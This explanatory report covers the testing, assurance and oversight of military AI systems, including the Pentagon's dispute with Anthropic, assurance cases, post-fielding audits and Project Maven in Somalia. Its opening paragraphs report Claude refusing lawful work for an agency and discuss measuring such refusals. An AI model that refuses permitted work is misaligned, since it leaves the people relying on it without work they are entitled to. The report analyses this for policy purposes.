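The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse to work when lives depended on it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government cited Claude's refusal to help researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

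Refusing a lawful task is also a failure of reliability, and testers can measure it. One incident at one agency is not enough to establish a refusal rate, but testers could give a model 300 lawful tasks and count the refusals. An update could change the result. Judge Gregory Katsas raised this problem at a hearing in May when he said that AI three months later would be "totally different", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This weakens any permanent judgement about a model, whether by its developer or the Pentagon.

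A developer can set limits of this kind and still win a military contract. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Planners need to know such terms before relying on a model, and they need a fallback for tasks the model may refuse.

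The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the Pentagon's designation under one law. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent, as Steptoe explains.

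The majority found the Pentagon's fear reasonable, which requires much less than showing that Claude was unreliable. It did not decide whether Amodei was right about autonomous weapons either. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request. He based this on only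 three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample for a prediction.

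## Deciding whether to field the system and checking it in use

Once a headquarters has test results, a red-team report and measurements of its reviewers, someone has to decide whether this evidence justifies using the system. An assurance case is a written argument that the system is acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for each part of that claim.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose this method for the Pentagon, whose AI office employs most of them. The main claim to be argued for any system is that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk throughout its service life. They want a single argument because separate reviews can leave some faults unchecked. A safety board may approve a robot's mechanical parts without realising that a doctored image could make it swerve, and security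 testers may miss this too because they look only for ordinary software vulnerabilities. The framework does not set an acceptable error rate or specify who approves the argument, so each organisation has to decide both.

### A short case for the running example

All the figures in this case are invented. The top claim is that the version tested in March may help analysts choose sites for closer study in two coastal provinces where about one site in ten is military, and that at least 80% of the sites they forward will be military. The claim covers only this use.

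| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data: someone has compared every database entry with an image in the past year | The data owner's log of 1,000 entries | 200 entries are overdue |
| Error rates: the system flags at least 86% of military objects and at most 7% of other sites | In an independent test, it flagged 270 of 300 military objects and 45 of 900 other sites | 20 of the 45 false flags came from just 80 walled compounds, and the test had no winter images |
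| Security: no one person can change the model, its settings or the no-strike list | Access records and the red team's report | The red team has not yet attacked the new two-person rule |
| Review: analysts stop at least 75% of false flags and keep at least 86% of correct ones | In full shifts with planted cases, they stopped 240 of 300 false flags and kept 270 of 300 correct ones | All the analysts were new to the software |

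The percentages in the first column are the less favourable ends of 95% confidence intervals. If every rate were that poor, analysts would pass on about 74 military objects and 16 other sites a day, a precision of 82%. The evidence therefore supports a claim of 80% precision but not 90%, although the test results suggest 90% on average. If only 50 of the 1,000 sites were military, the same rates would give a precision of 69%, so the claim has to specify how common military sites are.

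Even at 90%, nine wrong sites a day would reach the next stage. That may be acceptable when choosing sites to study but not when choosing targets to bomb, so a strike would need a separate case with further checks. Because of the gaps, analysts could also identify walled compounds without the software, set aside the 200 overdue entries until someone checks them, and stop using the system before winter unless it passes a test on winter images.

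People preparing an assurance case can also end up collecting only favourable evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its writers had left many hazards unresolved and assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. One remedy is to have someone outside the programme argue against the case before anyone signs it.

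### What a readiness level hides

The Pentagon has long rated new technology by technology readiness level. Level 1 means researchers have observed the basic principles, and level 9 means the system has worked in real operations. A senior official can compare 50 programmes by their levels in minutes, but would need weeks to read 50 assurance cases.

However, a readiness level describes how far development has progressed, not how often the system is wrong in a particular use. After the Iran war, Maven would presumably rate a 9 whether 5% or 50% of its flags were false. The level also doesn't show whether conditions will differ in the next place the system is used, such as a province with more walled compounds.

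Browne and Bailey would keep staged levels but add five criteria, each with its own minimum. Alignment means the output stays within the commander's aims and rules. Justified confidence means test evidence supports trust in the system. Governance covers oversight, version control and a way to shut the system down. The other two criteria are the readiness of the data and of the users.

Setting a separate minimum for each criterion prevents good scores from hiding a bad one. A system that scores 9 on four criteria and 2 on user readiness would average 7.6, which looks respectable even though the analysts using it have had almost no training. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that deciding whether a system is aligned enough is partly a value judgement. An assessor who passes a system on alignment should therefore write down the reasons, as in an assurance case.

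### Who accepts the remaining risk

American acquisition rules have traditionally set who can accept a risk according to its rating under the safety standard MIL-STD-882E. A program manager could accept low and medium risks, but serious risks had to be accepted by the executive above the manager, and high risks by the military department's top acquisition official. A representative of the users also had to agree to serious and high risks.

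This arrangement has a weakness when applied to targeting software. A wrong strike on an inhabited building always counts as catastrophic, so an optimistic estimate of its probability lowers the rank of the person who has to sign. The risk is serious if the probability is one in 10,000 over the system's life, but medium if it is below one in a million, and the program manager can accept a medium risk alone. A headquarters could avoid this by choosing the signatory based only on severity.

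Acquisition officials accept the risk of putting equipment into service. The commander accepts the risk of using it in a particular operation, and needs to see the list of gaps to do so. Either can also choose something between approval and rejection:

| Choice | In the running example | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited use | Analysts identify all 90 walled compounds without the software | 7.5 hours of work |
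| Lower pace | Analysts receive 60 flags instead of 135 | About 50 correct flags wait |
| Extra review | A second analyst with different sources checks 90 sites | 7.5 hours, and some real objects wrongly rejected |
| Trial beside the existing process | The software runs, but nobody choosing targets sees its flags | Any benefit waits until the trial ends |

The trial is the safest choice because the software's errors cannot reach the commander. It also shows how the software would have performed compared with the current staff. But a longer trial adds little evidence if the same 1,000 sites come up every day.

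### Comparing the system with the people it would replace

The software's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people make the same errors on their own. In a hypothetical trial, staff forward 60 military objects and four wrong sites a day without the software, and 81 military objects and nine wrong sites a day with it.

The software helps its users find 21 more real objects but adds five mistakes, raising the share of wrong sites from about 6% to 10%. If the commander needs only 60 real targets a day, the software makes matters worse, because a list with 60 real targets would also contain about seven wrong sites instead of four. The commander may still prefer to use the software if the extra 21 objects include launchers about to fire on a city. For a fair comparison, the groups working with and without the software need the same sites, the same hours and blind marking.

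Supporters of fast adoption argue that delay also leads to deaths, because the existing process already kills civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) analysed thousands of past incidents in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia to identify how civilians came to be harmed. In some, forces had not noticed that civilians were in the area of fire. Software that detected civilians in such cases could save lives from its first day in use, so an extra month of testing might lead to deaths that the software would have prevented.

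This argument is sound if the software is better than the existing process, but armed forces seldom publish the baseline, and without it nobody can tell whether the software is better. If the software prevents five wrong sites a day, a 30-day delay lets 150 through, but if it adds five a day, as in the invented trial, the same delay avoids 150.

Public comparisons mostly concern speed. In a clip included in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in Iran in two weeks. That would cut the labour per target more than a thousandfold. His claim is difficult to reconcile with General Caine's account of months or years of planning, and he gives no error rate for either war.

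Official counts of civilian deaths make a poor baseline. The Pentagon acknowledged that its strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Its assessors did not visit the sites or interview anyone, and they were still examining 15 other incidents. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, had estimated that at least 258 civilians may have died.

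### The 30-day aim and the work of testing

The Department of Defense's December 2024 testing manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, requires much of the evidence in the assurance case above. Testers must evaluate people and software together, including whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Survivability tests must include data poisoning, evasion and theft of the model. The program manager must decide in advance which events after fielding will trigger new tests. Testers must also support ways to detect changes in the data and to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

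The manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it does not cover the models that the Pentagon must adopt within 30 days of release under the January 2026 strategy. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy left the method to later guidance and created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing rules not required by law. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

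In March 2026 the Pentagon issued a request for an evaluation system. Such a system could shorten later tests, but only after someone has built it and checked that its scores are right.

The White House memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, replaced a directive from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum still addresses reliability through assurance, which the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) lists as one of its four pillars, with adoption, adaptation and accountability. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it, while repeating the demand for new models within a month.

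The government has a serious case for fielding systems quickly. An opponent adapts during a war, so a model that cannot recognise the latest decoys is dangerous too. If testing takes a year, the supplier may have replaced the model by the time the report is finished. Kapusta and colleagues add that separate offices often make developers repeat tests and write several versions of the same report, which delays a system without making it safer. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that operators will learn not to trust a model if nobody has established where it fails, and will bypass it.

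Whether 30 days is enough depends on how much work testers have done before the model arrives. The earlier plan for a 99% claim under 16 combinations of conditions needs 4,784 cases. If establishing the right answer takes ten minutes per case, five analysts need about 20 working days, nearly the whole month. If the headquarters already has these cases and has kept them from the developers, a vision model can work through them in hours. The remaining time could go to a red team and to planting ten errors a day among the analysts' flags, which would give 300 results over 30 days.

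Thirty days could therefore be enough to retest a replacement vision model for a use that the headquarters has already approved, but it is much too short for a first approval that starts without test cases. A one-month trial also cannot show how carefully analysts will check flags after six months. Language models take longer to test because experts have to grade each new set of summaries and plans. A general benchmark cannot replace that grading. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That range is too wide to predict performance on a particular task.

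*The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, by Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, also supports rapid updates. Schmidt approved the manual as the Pentagon's director of operational testing. The paper cites a 2024 Defense Science Board study that found the gap between fielding and testing was widening. It proposes counting validated results from development tests towards operational testing earlier. This would save time, but an assessor should still reserve some test cases the developer has never seen.

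### Checking the system after approval

The most direct check after approval is an audit of flags against later evidence. Each week, staff at the headquarters could pick 100 flags at random and compare them with newer images or reports from the ground. In the running example, one third of flags are normally false, so an audit should find about 33. The standard deviation, a measure of ordinary chance variation, is

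√(100 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 4.7

Three standard deviations above 33.3 is about 47.5, so the staff should investigate if more than 47 of the 100 flags are false. Chance alone would produce that many false flags in about one audit in 600, or roughly once every 11 years if audits are weekly.

This limit catches large changes quickly. In the earlier example of a move to a new province, where the share of false flags rose from 33% to 66%, the first audit would almost certainly exceed the limit. But if the share rose to only 40%, a single audit would have about a 6% chance of exceeding it. Combining four weeks of audits, with a limit of 161 false flags in 400, raises that chance to about 44%. Fewer than 20 false flags in 100 would also need an explanation, because the model may have improved or the auditors may have become less careful.

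Some flags will remain unresolved, for instance when cloud covers a site for weeks. Staff should report these separately instead of dropping them, because the model may make the most errors at the sites that are hardest to check. The audit should also include a sample of unflagged sites.

Override rates, the share of flags that analysts reject, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In the running example, careful analysts reject one third of flags. If that share fell to 10%, the model might have improved, or the analysts might have stopped checking. The audit can show which happened, because the number of false flags would fall if the model had improved but not if the analysts had stopped checking.

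Incident reports can reveal faults that the tests did not cover, such as a display that shows the wrong date after midnight. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, since it may rise only because staff feel safer admitting mistakes. The headquarters should also accept reports from local people and outside groups, especially if its own investigators never visit the sites.

Testers should retest the system whenever it or its use changes, without waiting for an audit to find a problem. For a new model, they should repeat the stored cases, the red-team attacks and the exercise with planted errors. For a new sensor or data source, they must measure the error rates again. A new mission requires a new assurance case, because the top claim of the old one no longer describes how the system is used. Until the results are in, staff can keep using the old version if the conditions it was approved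 for still hold.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there in December 2017. The Intercept published the article in November 2026 with Airwars, which supplied the data. The figures below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

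| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Much of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate per strike accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is weak. If the underlying share of strikes that harmed civilians had not changed, chance would produce a gap like that between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 roughly a quarter of the time.

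The comparison also cannot separate Maven's effects from those of other changes. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and writes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Airwars' version of the article, *Maven's dawn* (2026), notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven is also classified.

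The number of civilian deaths is also in dispute. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions there have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. The US military first reported no civilian deaths from a strike on 1 April 2018 and later admitted two. When US Africa Command said that 110 strikes had killed 800 terrorists, Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International told The Intercept (2019) it was implausible that no civilians were among the dead.

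Adjusting for the number of strikes would not settle the question either, because Maven was meant to find more targets. It could make each strike more accurate and still increase total deaths by making more strikes possible. Deaths per strike are therefore evidence about the software's accuracy, but judging the wider effect of introducing it requires looking at total deaths. Shabibi's claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is easier to defend than the causal link the headline suggests. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but these figures do not support that claim.

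Shabibi also describes one attack during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven's detection would count as correct in an accuracy test because there was a vehicle, but if Barakat's account is true, the error was in deciding who was inside.

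With better records, investigators could compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same region and against similar targets, starting with the months after the rules changed in 2017. Commanders might still have used Maven mainly for the hardest cases, which would bias the result. When the Pentagon introduces a new system, it could avoid this bias by choosing at random which units receive it first and recording civilian harm in the same way for all of them.
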